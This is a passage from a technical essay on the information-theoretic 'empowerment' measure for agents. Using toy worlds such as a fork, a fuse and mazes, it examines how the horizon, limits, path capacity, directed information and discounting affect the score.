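Since (1 − 1/L)ⁿ is at most e^(−n/L), the chance of survival is below any small δ once *n* reaches L ln(L/δ). The horizon needed to expose a postponing agent therefore grows in proportion to the longest life the agent can achieve, up to a logarithmic factor.

The number of places the agent can visit matters much less. With a survival probability of 0.9 per step, the score of the agent with one living state drops below 0.01 bits at 38 steps. The drop takes 54 steps with seven rooms and only 73 with a million rooms that are all one step apart. Extra rooms raise the score in proportion to the logarithm of their number, and the geometric decay soon cancels this gain.

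Lowering the risk of death at each step makes far more difference. Suppose the cautious action succeeds with probability 0.999, so an agent that always takes it lasts a thousand steps on average. With one living state, the agent's empowerment is 0.977 bits at five steps, 0.771 at a hundred and 0.223 at a thousand. It falls below 0.01 bits only after nearly 4,000 steps, about a hundred times as many as before. At five steps, its empowerment differs by only 0.023 bits from that of the agent in the fork.

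With seven rooms, the five-step comparison is wrong. The agent in the building scores 2.96 bits, nearly as many as with the fuse, and its score stays above the fork's until step 1,032. Published horizons are much shorter. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), for example, uses five steps for an agent with a limited store of internal energy, so that the agent can take other rooms into account while the calculation stays manageable. Five steps may be enough for finding doorways, but they are far too few to reflect a danger of one in a thousand per step.

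For the building at 1,032 steps, the general method for computing empowerment would have to list about 10⁹³² action sequences. Value iteration finds the highest chance of being alive at step *n* without listing them. It lets the agent react to what it sees, so its answer may be higher than the open-loop qₙ, but because the bound rises with qₙ, it still holds when the higher value is used. For the building, 1,032 rounds over seven rooms are enough to show that the agent has less than one bit of empowerment left.

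## What happens to empowerment as the horizon grows without limit?

The horizon needed to expose a postponing agent depends on how long the agent could last, which is often unknown. We could avoid choosing a horizon by letting *n* grow and reporting the value the score settles on. Turner and colleagues reject this idea because in some simple worlds the score never settles. In many others it does, but the value can mean quite different things.

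### When every run must end

In a finite world with one end state that the agent cannot avoid, empowerment tends to zero as the horizon grows. This follows from the bound in the previous section. The limit is the same whether the agent can delay the end for ten steps or ten million.

If there are several possible ends, the limit is the agent's capacity to choose among them. Let C be the capacity of the channel from the agent's whole endless sequence of actions to the end it finally reaches. Let *m* be the number of ends, *k* the number of living states, and qₙ, as before, the highest probability of being alive at step *n*. Once qₙ is below one half,

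$$C - q_n\log_2 m \;\le\; E_n \;\le\; C + H(q_n) + q_n \log_2 k$$

where H(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q.

Both sides come from bounding the uncertainty that remains about the final end once the state at step *n* is known, and vice versa. The left side holds because the state at step *n* determines the final end unless the agent is still alive, which has probability at most qₙ and leaves at most log₂ m bits of uncertainty. The right side holds because, given the final end, there are at most H(qₙ) bits of uncertainty about whether the agent was still alive at step *n* and, if it was, at most log₂ k bits about which state it was in. The extra terms all vanish as qₙ goes to zero, which it does because the argument for geometric decay still works if we treat all the ends as a single end.

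Suppose the steering in the fork is unreliable, and one time in ten the agent lands in the branch it didn't choose. Then C is 0.531 bits, as with the noisy left and right actions earlier. Nothing changes after the first action, so empowerment is the same at every horizon, and later actions can't recover the 0.469 bits lost to noise.

In the fuse with seven rooms and two exits, empowerment reaches its limit at step 11, when it falls from 3.17 bits to one bit, the value of choosing between the two permanent states.

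If the agent risks dying at each step, rather than dying at a fixed time, its empowerment approaches the limit gradually. In the seven-room building where each step kills the agent with probability 0.1, adding a door to a second permanent state increases the effective number of outcomes (2 raised to the empowerment) by exactly one. This is because the agent gains nothing by waiting before it leaves, and leaving never produces the same state as staying.

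| Empowerment in bits at horizon | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven rooms, one end | 2.56 | 1.66 | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Seven rooms, door to a second end | 2.78 | 2.06 | 1.57 | 1.18 | 1.007 | 1 |

The door adds 0.23 bits of empowerment at a horizon of one step and 0.99 bits at fifty. The agent can choose between the two ends at every horizon, but at short horizons the choice of room accounts for most of its empowerment.

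The limit can also be higher than empowerment at short horizons, as it is for the passenger in the sealed train, who has zero empowerment over any horizon that ends before the doors open.

### When the agent can pause

Suppose that one of the agent's actions leaves every state exactly as it is. The agent can then follow any sequence of *n* actions with a pause, so that the state at step *n* + 1 is the same as the state at step *n*. It can therefore transmit at least as much in *n* + 1 steps as in *n*:

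$$E_{n+1} \ge E_n$$

The argument also works in a noisy world, as long as the pause is reliable. In a finite world, empowerment also can't exceed the logarithm of the number of states, so it must converge to a limit.

Staying put in the burning building is not a pause in this sense, because the fuse keeps burning. No agent that faces an unavoidable end can have a true pause while it is alive, since it could then pause forever and avoid the end. Where a true pause exists, the score at a short horizon is a minimum for every longer one, so the sudden drop at step 11 of the fuse can't happen.

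In a deterministic world where the agent can stay put, the limit is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can ever reach. For example, in a house with six connected rooms upstairs and a trapdoor to a cellar that has three connected rooms and no way back up, the limit is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, upstairs and log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, in the cellar. The limit is lower in the cellar because falling through the trapdoor permanently removes options. But it is the same in all six upstairs rooms, however many steps each is from the trapdoor. If the agent can get from every state to every other, the limit is the same in all of them and can't be used to rank them.

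This happens in the maze that Klyubin and colleagues used in 2005, a ten-by-ten grid with walls between some cells. The agent can step in four directions or do nothing, and a step into a wall leaves it where it was. Klyubin and colleagues calculated its empowerment for horizons of up to ten steps, and Salge and colleagues later did so for a horizon of a hundred.

| Horizon | Lowest score (bits) | Highest score (bits) | Cells within reach |
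|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.32 | 2 to 5 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 3.70 | 3 to 13 |
| 5 | 3.46 | 5.52 | 11 to 46 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 6.41 | about 23 to 85 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 6.64 | 100 |

At five steps, the agent can reach about four times as many cells from the best position as from the worst. At ten steps, Klyubin and colleagues found that empowerment tends to be higher in cells with a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze, so it still reflects something about the layout. At a hundred steps, the agent can reach all hundred cells from any starting point, so empowerment is log₂ 100 everywhere. The same would be true of any maze of a hundred connected cells, because the shortest route between two cells visits no cell twice and therefore takes at most 99 steps, and the agent can use up the spare steps by waiting.

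Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". An agent that can reach everything has no reason to prefer one place to another, and they compare it to the gods of the Trojan War, who needed human fighters with limited powers to act meaningfully. They also describe how too much perception makes empowerment the same everywhere. If the agent's sensor recorded every action it had ever taken, each action sequence would give a different reading, and empowerment would be n log₂|A| bits in every cell, or about 232 bits with five actions and a hundred steps.

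The flat map cannot help an agent find a good place to stand. It does correctly describe the agent's permanent control, because no move in this maze puts any cell out of reach for good.

Noise can keep the limit lower, and its effect depends on whether the agent can react to what it sees. Suppose there are two places, pausing always works, and an attempt to switch places succeeds nine times in ten. An agent that fixes its actions in advance should try to switch at most once, because a second attempt would undo a success more often than it would correct a failure. Its empowerment is 0.763 bits at every horizon. An agent that can see where it is can keep trying until it succeeds and then pause. Its empowerment is 0.763 bits at one step, 0.960 at two and 0.994 at three, approaching one bit as the horizon grows.

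### When the agent has to keep moving

If the agent cannot pause, the limit may not exist. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the *n*-step empowerment of one state depends on whether *n* is even. This can happen in a world with only three rooms. Suppose the agent must step from a hub into one of two side rooms, and from either side room back to the hub. If it starts in the hub, then after an odd number of steps it is in a side room of its choice, so its empowerment is one bit. After an even number of steps it is back in the hub whatever it did, so its empowerment is zero. As the horizon grows, empowerment keeps alternating between these two values.

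An agent that starts in a side room gets the opposite sequence, 0, 1, 0, 1. However long the horizon is, which starting point appears to offer more control depends only on whether the number of steps is odd or even.

In a finite deterministic world, the score eventually either settles on one value or repeats in a cycle like this. The set of states the agent can occupy at step *n* + 1 depends only on the set it can occupy at step *n*. There are finitely many such sets, so one must recur, and from then on the scores repeat in the same order.

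If the agent can get from every state to every other, the repetition depends on the lengths of its round trips. In the hub world, every round trip takes an even number of steps, so the agent alternates between two groups of states, the hub and the side rooms. An agent that must move to a neighbouring square at every step on a three-by-three chequerboard likewise alternates between the five squares of one colour and the four of the other, and its score eventually alternates between 2.32 bits and 2 bits. On a four-by-four board, the agent still switches colour at every step, but each colour has eight squares, so the score settles at 3 bits.

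The alternation ends if the agent can stay put in just one of the side rooms. From step 4 on, it can then be in any of the three rooms, wherever it started, so its empowerment is log₂ 3.

So Turner and colleagues are right that the limit can't serve as a general definition. The failure is mild in deterministic worlds, though, because one could average the score over a full cycle of horizons. In the hub world, this average is half a bit from every room. But the average gives every state in a connected world the same score, which is the weakness seen in the flat maze.

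### When noise never ends the run

In the fork and the fuse, a long horizon tests whether the agent's choices last, because the outcome eventually becomes permanent. It doesn't necessarily do so in a world with no end states, because the agent keeps acting until the state is read.

Suppose that at each step an agent sets a lamp to on or off, and a faulty circuit then flips it with probability 0.1. Only the last setting affects the lamp's final state, so empowerment is 0.531 bits at every horizon. To measure how long a setting lasts, suppose instead that the agent sets the lamp only at step 1. After *n* steps, the lamp differs from that setting with probability (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2.

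| Bits at horizon | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sets the lamp at every step (empowerment) | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Agent sets the lamp at step 1 only | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.079 | 0.0083 | 0.0001 |

The fork with unreliable steering also has an empowerment of 0.531 bits at every horizon, but the agent there makes a single choice whose effect lasts forever. Here the agent makes a new choice at every step, and the effect of each choice is nearly gone after ten steps. Empowerment therefore can't distinguish the two cases, however long the horizon.

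The maze has the same property without any noise. At a horizon of a thousand steps, the last 99 actions are enough to bring the agent to any cell, whatever it did in the first 901. Testing whether early choices have lasting effects requires setting the number of actions separately from the time of the reading, as in the lower row of the table. It also requires specifying what the agent does after its last choice, which the standard definition does not require.

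However, late actions don't always keep the score up. If the lamp's switch is replaced with a button that reverses the lamp, an agent that fixes its presses in advance can't know whether the lamp will be on when it presses. Only whether it presses an odd or even number of times matters, and each random flip makes that harder to infer from the lamp. Its scores are exactly those in the lower row of the table, so they fall to zero even though nothing in this world ever ends.

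The agent doesn't know the state in which its later actions will take effect. Salge and colleagues report a general result by Philippe Capdepuy that an agent with no information about the current state never scores higher than the average score of one that knows it. An agent that can look at the lamp before its last press keeps its 0.531 bits at every horizon. A limit of zero in the open-loop version therefore doesn't prove that the agent faces an unavoidable end, because it may only mean that the agent has to act without observing the current state.

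### What counts as a different state

In the fuse with rooms, the agent always reached the same ended state, whichever room it was in when the run ended. If the description of the world also includes where a dead agent lies, an agent that lets go, or whose fuse runs out, stays permanently in the room it was in. From step 2 to step 10 there are fourteen possible endpoints, alive or dead in each of seven rooms, which gives 3.81 bits. From step 11 only the seven dead endpoints remain, so empowerment stays at 2.81 bits. The doomed agent now has higher empowerment than the agent in the fork at every horizon, although it lives no longer than before and can do nothing new.

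A log that records when the run ended has a similar effect on the plain fuse. The run can end at any of eleven steps, so the score rises to log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits, at step 10 and stays there. Postponing the end now changes the log permanently, so the score doesn't show at any horizon that the agent has only postponed the end.

The formula works correctly in both cases. Each of the seven resting places is an absorbing state. The limit is still the capacity to choose among the ends, but the description splits one end into several. Klyubin and colleagues' assumption that all actions have the same effect once the agent is dead doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees a score of zero only for an agent already dead. An agent about to die may still be able to choose where it dies.

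Their own experiments show that empowerment depends on what the agent perceives. When they removed the pushable box's position from the agent's sensor, the higher scores near the box disappeared, although the agent could still push the box. With a box that the agent couldn't move, adding or removing its position made no difference, because a detail raises the score only if the agent can influence it.

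*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this selection explicit in its definition. An agent need not care about its entire future state, so the formula includes a "sensor", a matrix that picks out the components the agent seeks to control. For the doomed agent with seven resting places, a sensor that shows the room only while the agent is alive brings the limit back to zero.

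Leaving out detail can never raise the score, but it can easily remove control that matters. For example, the agent in the fork scores zero if its sensor shows only whether the run has ended. The formula doesn't account for what states mean, so someone has to decide which ends to treat as different. It's worth distinguishing a branch that leads to a repair shop from one that leads to a scrapyard, but probably not worth recording the spot on the floor where a machine stopped.

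There is also good reason to include history in the state. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that a goal such as eating an apple after finishing the coffee depends on the order of events, so it corresponds to a set of states only if each state includes the history that led to it. After the agent is gone, such states still include everything it influenced, so a doomed agent's empowerment need not return to zero.

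### Worlds with infinitely many states

In an infinite world, the limit can mislead even when there is only one possible end. Suppose the sensor shows only whether the agent is alive. The agent's first action sets its lifespan to any whole number, and after that it can only wait. At every horizon *n*, the agent can pick a lifespan that leaves it alive or one that leaves it dead, so its empowerment is one bit. The limit is therefore also one bit, as in the fork, although every possible lifespan is finite and every run reaches the same end.

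The reason is that the definition chooses the best probabilities afresh for each horizon. To get one bit at step *n*, the agent must pick a lifespan longer than *n* half the time. If it instead sticks to one way of choosing, the information eventually disappears. An agent that picks evenly from 1 to 1,000 transmits one bit at step 500 and nothing from step 1,000 on. Writing Yₙ for the sensor reading at step *n* and *p* for the way the agent chooses its lifespan, we have

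$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\max_p I(A;Y_n) = 1 \qquad\text{but}\qquad \max_p \lim_{n\to\infty} I(A;Y_n) = 0$$

In a finite world with unavoidable ends, the order makes no difference, because the chance of survival falls however the agent acts. In the infinite world, qₙ is one at every horizon, because for each *n* some choice survives that long. But no single choice survives for every *n*. If the longest possible lifespan in a finite world is a million steps, the score eventually falls to zero, but up to a horizon of 999,999 it exactly matches the score in the infinite world.

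A similar problem can arise without infinitely many first actions, even when the agent has only two actions per step. Suppose the agent survives to step *n* with probability 1/n whatever it does. While it is alive, the state contains a list of all its actions so far, and when it dies the list disappears. At step *n*, an observer finds the list with probability 1/n and then learns *n* bits. Empowerment is therefore exactly one bit at every horizon, even though the chance of being alive goes to zero. The growth of the list exactly offsets the falling chance of finding it, which could not continue forever in a world with finitely many states.

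Death has to come only slightly faster to rule this out. With one unavoidable end and |A| actions per step, timing contributes at most H(qₙ) bits once qₙ is below one half, and position while alive contributes at most qₙ times the n log₂|A| bits that the agent's actions can hold:

$$E_n \le H(q_n) + n\,q_n \log_2 |A|$$

If qₙ falls faster than 1/n, so that n·qₙ goes to zero, the limit is zero however many states the world has.

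## Does reading the whole path instead of the endpoint remove the problem?

Empowerment depends on a single reading at step *n*, so earlier events count only if they affect that reading. Turner and colleagues think this is a defect. They describe two starting states, s₃ and s₄, that have equal empowerment at every horizon, although the agent has more control over the course of events from s₄.

The simplest worlds that fit their description have two steps. From s₃, the agent moves to one of two black states, and each black state leads to its own red state, where the agent stays for good. From s₄, the agent also moves to one of two black states, but from each it can reach either red state. In both worlds, the agent can be in one of two states at every step after the start, so empowerment is always one bit.

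Suppose the left black state and the right red state each carry a reward of 1, and the other states carry none. An agent that starts from s₄ can collect both rewards by passing through the left black state and then the right red one. An agent that starts from s₃ can collect only one, because in that case the left black state leads only to the left red state.

Turner and colleagues suggest that one might repair empowerment by measuring the capacity from the agent's actions to the whole paths that *stationary policies* produce. A stationary policy always takes the same action in the same state. There are two such paths from s₃ and four from s₄, so the repaired scores are one bit and two bits, which ranks s₄ above s₃ as they want. They don't develop the idea because they prefer a measure based on rewards.

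### From endpoints to paths

Without the restriction to stationary policies, the *path capacity* over *n* steps is

$$E^{\text{path}}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1 \ldots a_n)} I(A_1 \ldots A_n;\, S_1 \ldots S_n \mid s)$$

In a deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of different paths the agent can take.

The formula is for an open-loop agent. For a closed-loop agent, mutual information can mistake watching for influence. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin ten times, and after each toss the agent's next action copies the result. The ten actions and the ten tosses share nine bits of mutual information, yet the agent has no effect on the coin. James Massey's *directed information*, from 1990, avoids this mistake:

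$$I(A_{1:n} \to S_{1:n}) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_{1:t};\, S_t \mid S_{1:t-1})$$

Here A₁:ₜ stands for the actions from step 1 to step *t*. Each term is the information that these actions carry about the state at step *t*, beyond what the earlier states reveal. In the coin example every term is zero. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) restates a conservation law that accounts for the missing nine bits. Under this law, mutual information is the sum of the directed information from actions to observations and that from observations back to actions. An open-loop agent doesn't respond to observations, so the second part is zero and the two measures agree.

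Capdepuy's *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2011) used directed information to extend empowerment to closed-loop agents. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, by Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, also develops a version that accounts for feedback. Following this work, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues take the maximum directed information from a human's actions to the full path over a fixed window, where each action may depend on everything that has happened so far. If a run ends early, they repeat the absorbing state to fill the window, so every path has the same length and still shows when the run ended.

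This score is never below the endpoint score. For an open-loop agent, the chain rule gives

$$I(A;\, S_1 \ldots S_n) = I(A;\, S_n) + I(A;\, S_1 \ldots S_{n-1} \mid S_n)$$

and the last term can't be negative. Allowing the agent to react can only raise the maximum further. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore call their version the "most generous" way to measure the influence an environment affords.

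In their own example, when the robot assists, the human can enter any of four rooms and then stays there. Over three steps there are 13 paths, because the human can enter each room at step 1, 2 or 3, or can wait throughout. This gives the 3.70 bits reported earlier. The endpoint score is 1.38 bits lower only because it doesn't count when the human entered. Over a hundred steps there are 401 paths and the path score is 8.65 bits, although the human still has the same four rooms to choose from.

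Reading the path can also count influence that the agent can't direct. In the earlier example, a switch worked normally or in reverse at random, so an agent that chose its press in advance couldn't control whether the light came on. But if the path includes the switch's setting, an observer can work out from the setting and the light which way the agent pressed, and the path capacity is one bit.

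### The fuse keeps its credit for good

In the plain fuse, each of the eleven possible ending times gives a different path. In every window of eleven steps or more, the path capacity is therefore log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits, while the endpoint score is zero. Reading the path has the same effect as the log of ending times in the previous section, but without adding anything to the world.

With seven rooms, the doomed agent scores far higher. There are 7ᵏ⁻¹ paths that end at step *k*, because the agent can be in any of seven rooms at each earlier step. The total over all eleven ending times is about 330 million paths, or 28.30 bits.

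| Bits for a window of | 1 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuse, endpoint | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuse, path | 1 | 2.58 | 3.46 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| Fuse with rooms, endpoint | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuse with rooms, path | 3 | 14.26 | 28.30 | 28.30 | 28.30 |
| Fork, endpoint or path | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Path capacity resolves the objection about s₃ and s₄, but it makes the error about the fuse permanent, whereas the endpoint score made that error only until step 11. A longer fuse also makes the error larger. If the agent can hold on a thousand times, the path score gives the plain fuse 9.97 bits in any window long enough to contain it.

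The restriction to stationary policies doesn't help here. In the fuse example, a full description of the state includes how much of the fuse is left, so no living state occurs twice. A stationary policy can prescribe letting go at any length, so all eleven ending times remain available. The restriction does matter when states recur. In the world with a hub and two side rooms, an unrestricted agent that starts in the hub gains one bit of path capacity every two steps, without limit. Under a stationary policy, it must choose the same side room every time, so its path capacity stays at one bit.

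Chance doesn't remove the credit either. For a closed-loop agent, path capacity obeys a recursion that works backwards from the end of the window:

$$E^{\text{path}}_{n+1}(s) = \max_{p(a)} \left[ I(A;\, S' \mid s) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\, E^{\text{path}}_{n}(s') \right]$$

Here S′ is the next state. The first term is the information that one action puts into the next state, and the second is the average path capacity of what follows. The recursion holds because the state includes everything about the past that affects the future. With the recursion, path capacity takes much less computation than the endpoint score because it doesn't require listing action sequences.

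In the cautious-or-reckless world, where a cautious action succeeds with probability 0.9, solving the maximisation at each step gives

$$E^{\text{path}}_n = \log_2\left(1 + \beta + \beta^2 + \cdots + \beta^n\right), \qquad \beta = 0.9 \times 0.1^{1/9} \approx 0.697$$

At one step this is the Z-channel capacity from earlier. As the window grows, the sum approaches 1/(1 − β), about 3.30, and the score approaches 1.72 bits.

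| Bits for a window of | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving if always cautious | 0.9 | 0.590 | 0.349 | 0.122 | 0.0052 |
| Endpoint | 0.763 | 0.398 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0.0027 |
| Path | 0.763 | 1.55 | 1.69 | 1.72 | 1.72 |

At fifty steps the agent is almost certainly dead, and its path score is more than 600 times its endpoint score. If the cautious action succeeds with probability 0.999, the path score approaches 6.99 bits. Restricting the agent to stationary policies lowers the score in this world, because the agent can then only be always cautious or always reckless. But the score is then 0.763 bits in every window, so it doesn't shrink as the window grows.

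Dividing the path score by the window length *n*, to give bits per step, still leaves the building scoring 28 times as high as the fork, because both scores have the same divisor. In a finite world with unavoidable ends, an agent can put at most log₂|A| bits into each step of its life, so its path capacity is at most L log₂|A|, where L is the longest average lifetime it can achieve. This bound doesn't grow with *n*, so dividing by *n* sends the score of every doomed agent to zero as the window grows. But the fork's score also goes to zero, since one bit over a hundred steps is 0.01 bits per step.

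### Acting early and reading late

Empowerment normally uses the same *n* for the number of actions and the time of the reading. Abel and colleagues relax this. Massey's formula needs two sequences of equal length that both begin at step 1, and they wanted to measure influence between any two stretches of an agent's life. Their *generalized directed information* runs from an action window, steps *a* to *b*, to an observation window, steps *c* to *d*:

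$$I(A_{a:b} \to O_{c:d}) = \sum_{i=\max(a,c)}^{d} I(A_{a:\min(b,i)};\, O_i \mid A_{1:a-1},\, O_{1:i-1})$$

O stands for observations, and empowerment is the maximum of this quantity over a chosen set of agents. If the whole action window comes after the observation window, empowerment is correctly zero.

Taken literally, the formula gives the fork zero bits when the action window is at step 1 and the observation window is at step 20, even though this setup looks like a direct test of whether a choice has a lasting effect. Each term counts only what an observation reveals beyond all the earlier ones, including those from before the observation window. In the fork, the observation at step 1 already reveals the agent's choice, so the one at step 20 adds nothing. The fuse also gets zero, so the two agents tie again.

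Conditioning on earlier observations prevents the same information from counting twice, so scores for neighbouring observation windows add up to the score for the combined window. In the fork, the whole bit belongs to the first observation, and in the fuse, the 3.46 bits come from the first ten. These scores show when information first arrives, but measuring how long an effect lasts requires leaving the earlier observations out of the conditioning or assuming that the sensor is blank until the window opens.

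Abel and colleagues claim that their measure equals the endpoint score of Klyubin and colleagues when both windows cover steps 1 to *n* and the agent is open-loop. The fuse is a counterexample, since at eleven steps their measure gives 3.46 bits and the endpoint score is zero. The error is in the last step of their proof, which treats the information in all *n* observations as if it were the information in the final one.

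Another difficulty is that the result depends on what the agent does between its last counted action and the reading. If the maximum covers every possible agent, it includes agents that remember their first action and keep repeating it. Suppose an agent sets the lamp with the faulty circuit from the previous section at random at step 1, then repeats that setting at every later step. At any horizon, the lamp's state carries 0.531 bits about the first action. At long horizons, the first action's own effect is gone, and the information remains only because the agent kept repeating the setting.

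Because Abel and colleagues let the user choose the set of agents, one can rule this out by fixing the later behaviour. Suppose the agent chooses freely for *k* steps and then follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state. Its *early-action score* is

$$E_{k,n}(s) = \max_{p(a_1 \ldots a_k)} I(A_1 \ldots A_k;\, S_n \mid s), \qquad n \ge k$$

When *n* equals *k*, this is ordinary empowerment. After that, it can only fall or stay level as *n* grows. The early actions affect the state at step *n* + 1 only through the state at step *n*, and passing information through another step can't create more of it. A score that never rises and can't go below zero must settle, so this one has a limit even in the hub world, where ordinary empowerment alternates for ever. (This assumes a reading of the full state. A sensor that shows only part of it may miss an effect at first and pick it up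 later.)

The table below gives the score when the agent has one free action and then follows the rule named in the row.

| Bits when the reading is at step | 1 | 2 | 10 | 11 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, any rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fuse, then hold on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuse, then let go | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuse with rooms, then stay put | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuse with rooms, then move at random | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

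A late enough reading separates the fork from both fuses under every rule. The separation comes from reading late, since ordinary empowerment at eleven steps achieves it too. If the agent goes on holding, the fuse still ties with the fork at step 10, so someone still has to know how late to read. As the last row shows, the separate windows also stop the building from getting credit for places the agent only passes through, because random movement erases the choice of room within a step.

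The gain is larger in worlds that never end. In the house with a trapdoor to the cellar, the limit of ordinary empowerment was 3.17 bits in all six upstairs rooms, regardless of their distance from the trapdoor. Suppose the agent has one free action and then wanders around whichever floor it is on, sometimes staying put and never using the trapdoor. A late observation then reveals little more than which floor the agent is on. The score tends to one bit in the room with the trapdoor and to zero in the other five. With two free actions, it also tends to one bit in the rooms next door. The number of free actions, *k*, now serves as a horizon, but it measures how soon the agent can make a lasting choice.

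That makes the result depend on *k* and on the rule, and neither has an obvious default. If the free actions run out before the doors open, the passenger in the sealed train has an early-action score of zero at every reading. If the wandering agent upstairs sometimes falls through the trapdoor, it will end up in the cellar whatever it did first, so the score tends to zero everywhere.

Shorter windows would make computation easier. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, shorten them for plasticity, the information that flows the other way, from an agent's observations to its actions. They replace the long windows with a discounted sum of one-step terms that each depend only on the preceding state and action, so value iteration can find the best policy. In a test world with two states, policies with the same value under their equation sometimes had different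 total plasticity, so the sum isn't a substitute for the full measure. A more basic problem for measuring lasting effects is that no one-step term links an action at step 1 to a state at step 20.

Late reading also has a drawback for s₃ and s₄. With two free actions, both states score one bit at every reading from step 2 on, because the agent has left the black states by then, so s₄ loses its advantage again. No choice of windows can preserve that advantage and still ignore the fuse, because a window that includes step 1 captures both which black state the agent was in and whether it was holding on, neither of which can be recovered from the end of the path.

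The example from Turner and colleagues is persuasive because they put a reward on a black state, which gives the agent a reason to care about passing through it. Someone could just as easily reward every step the agent stays alive, and then holding on to the fuse would matter for the same reason. Whether to credit a state the agent only passes through depends on what that state is worth, and neither endpoints nor paths contain that information.

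## Does discounting remove the need to choose a horizon?

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by earning rewards, often counts future rewards however far ahead they are, but gives later ones less weight. Researchers multiply a reward *t* steps ahead by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment's horizon does not depend on the agent's discount rate. The obvious fix is to discount empowerment too, so that researchers don't have to choose a single step as the horizon.

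### A clock that rings at random

Discounting is equivalent to looking at the world at a random time. Imagine a clock that has a 1 − γ chance of ringing at each step, starting at step 0, whatever the agent does. The chance that it first rings at step *t* is (1 − γ)γᵗ, which for γ = 0.9 is 10% at step 0, 9% at step 1 and 8.1% at step 2. If τ is the step at which the clock rings and r(s) is the reward for being in state *s*, then

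$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[r(S_t)] = \mathbb{E}[r(S_\tau)]$$

So the discounted total, multiplied by 1 − γ, is the expected reward at one random moment. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) traces this view of discounting to Derman in 1970.

Fox (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, remarks that people often mistake the discounted setting for one with an infinite horizon. Discounting by γ is equivalent to stopping with probability 1 − γ at each step, so the process is certain to stop eventually, and steps far beyond 1/(1 − γ) contribute almost nothing. Counting from step 0, the average stopping time is γ/(1 − γ), which is step 1 for γ = 0.5, step 9 for γ = 0.9 and step 99 for γ = 0.99. A discount factor therefore sets a timescale much as *n* does, but the weight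 on later steps shrinks gradually instead of dropping to zero after a fixed step.

The clock here sets only when someone looks, not when the agent dies. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that a constant γ may misrepresent endings that depend on states or actions, and the end of the fuse depends on both.

*Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* also notes that the equivalence holds only in expectation. This matters for empowerment because mutual information isn't the expected value of a fixed reward attached to each state. Calculating empowerment from the state observed once, at the random stopping time, gives a different number from calculating it at every horizon and adding up the discounted values.

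### Empowerment when the clock rings

Ji and colleagues read the state once. Their agent picks a *skill*, a complete rule for responding to whatever state it finds itself in, and follows it until the clock rings. If Z is the skill, the score is

$$E_\gamma(s) = \max I(Z;\, S_\tau \mid s)$$

where the maximum runs over the available skills and over the probabilities of picking them. Because a skill can react to what happens, this is a closed-loop measure. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) also reads the state at a discounted random time, and notes that some earlier work used a fixed *n*.

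Ji and colleagues tested the definition on an eight-by-eight grid divided by a wall with one door. With the door in the middle of the wall, it is the most empowered place at γ = 0.5. With the door in a corner, the most empowered places at γ = 0.5 are the centres of the two halves, and the door doesn't stand out. At γ = 0.95, empowerment is high around the door in both grids. The agent's state is read at step 1 on average when γ = 0.5 and at step 19 when γ = 0.95, so at the lower value an agent in the middle of one half rarely gets through a corner door before the reading.

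A theorem about repeated attempts explains why empowerment is high at the doorway. Suppose the agent keeps starting from the same place, and each attempt lasts for a random time that depends on γ. Empowerment equals the average reduction in the logarithm of the expected number of attempts needed to hit a state when the agent commits to one skill instead of drawing a new one each time. This reduction is large at a doorway because going left and going right lead to quite different places. But changing γ still changes the empowerment map, as changing *n* did in the 2005 mazes, and the theorem can't be used to choose between the two maps because it holds at every γ.

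### The fuse and the fork under a discount

Suppose a sensor in the plain fuse shows only whether the run is alive or ended. If the agent lets go at once, the run is alive only at step 0, so the sensor shows "alive" with probability 1 − γ. If the agent holds on throughout, the run is alive from step 0 to step 10, and the probability is 1 − γ¹¹. Every other skill gives a probability between these two, and the agent transmits the most information by using only the two extreme skills. The capacity is 0.319 bits at γ = 0.5, 0.284 at 0.9 and 0.035 at 0.99.

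The fork scores γ bits because the clock rings at step 0, before the agent has chosen, with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise the reading shows which branch the agent chose. Ji and colleagues prove more generally that a choice among K permanent states scores γ log₂ K bits.

At a fixed horizon, it made no difference whether the state recorded the remaining fuse, because every surviving run had the same amount left. At a random time it matters, because an observer who can see the remaining fuse knows whether the agent is alive because it held on or because the random time came before it could act. The table therefore also gives the score for the full state, including the remaining fuse.

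| Bits at discount factor | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average step of the reading | 1 | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| Fuse, sensor shows alive or ended | 0.319 | 0.284 | 0.035 | 0.0036 |
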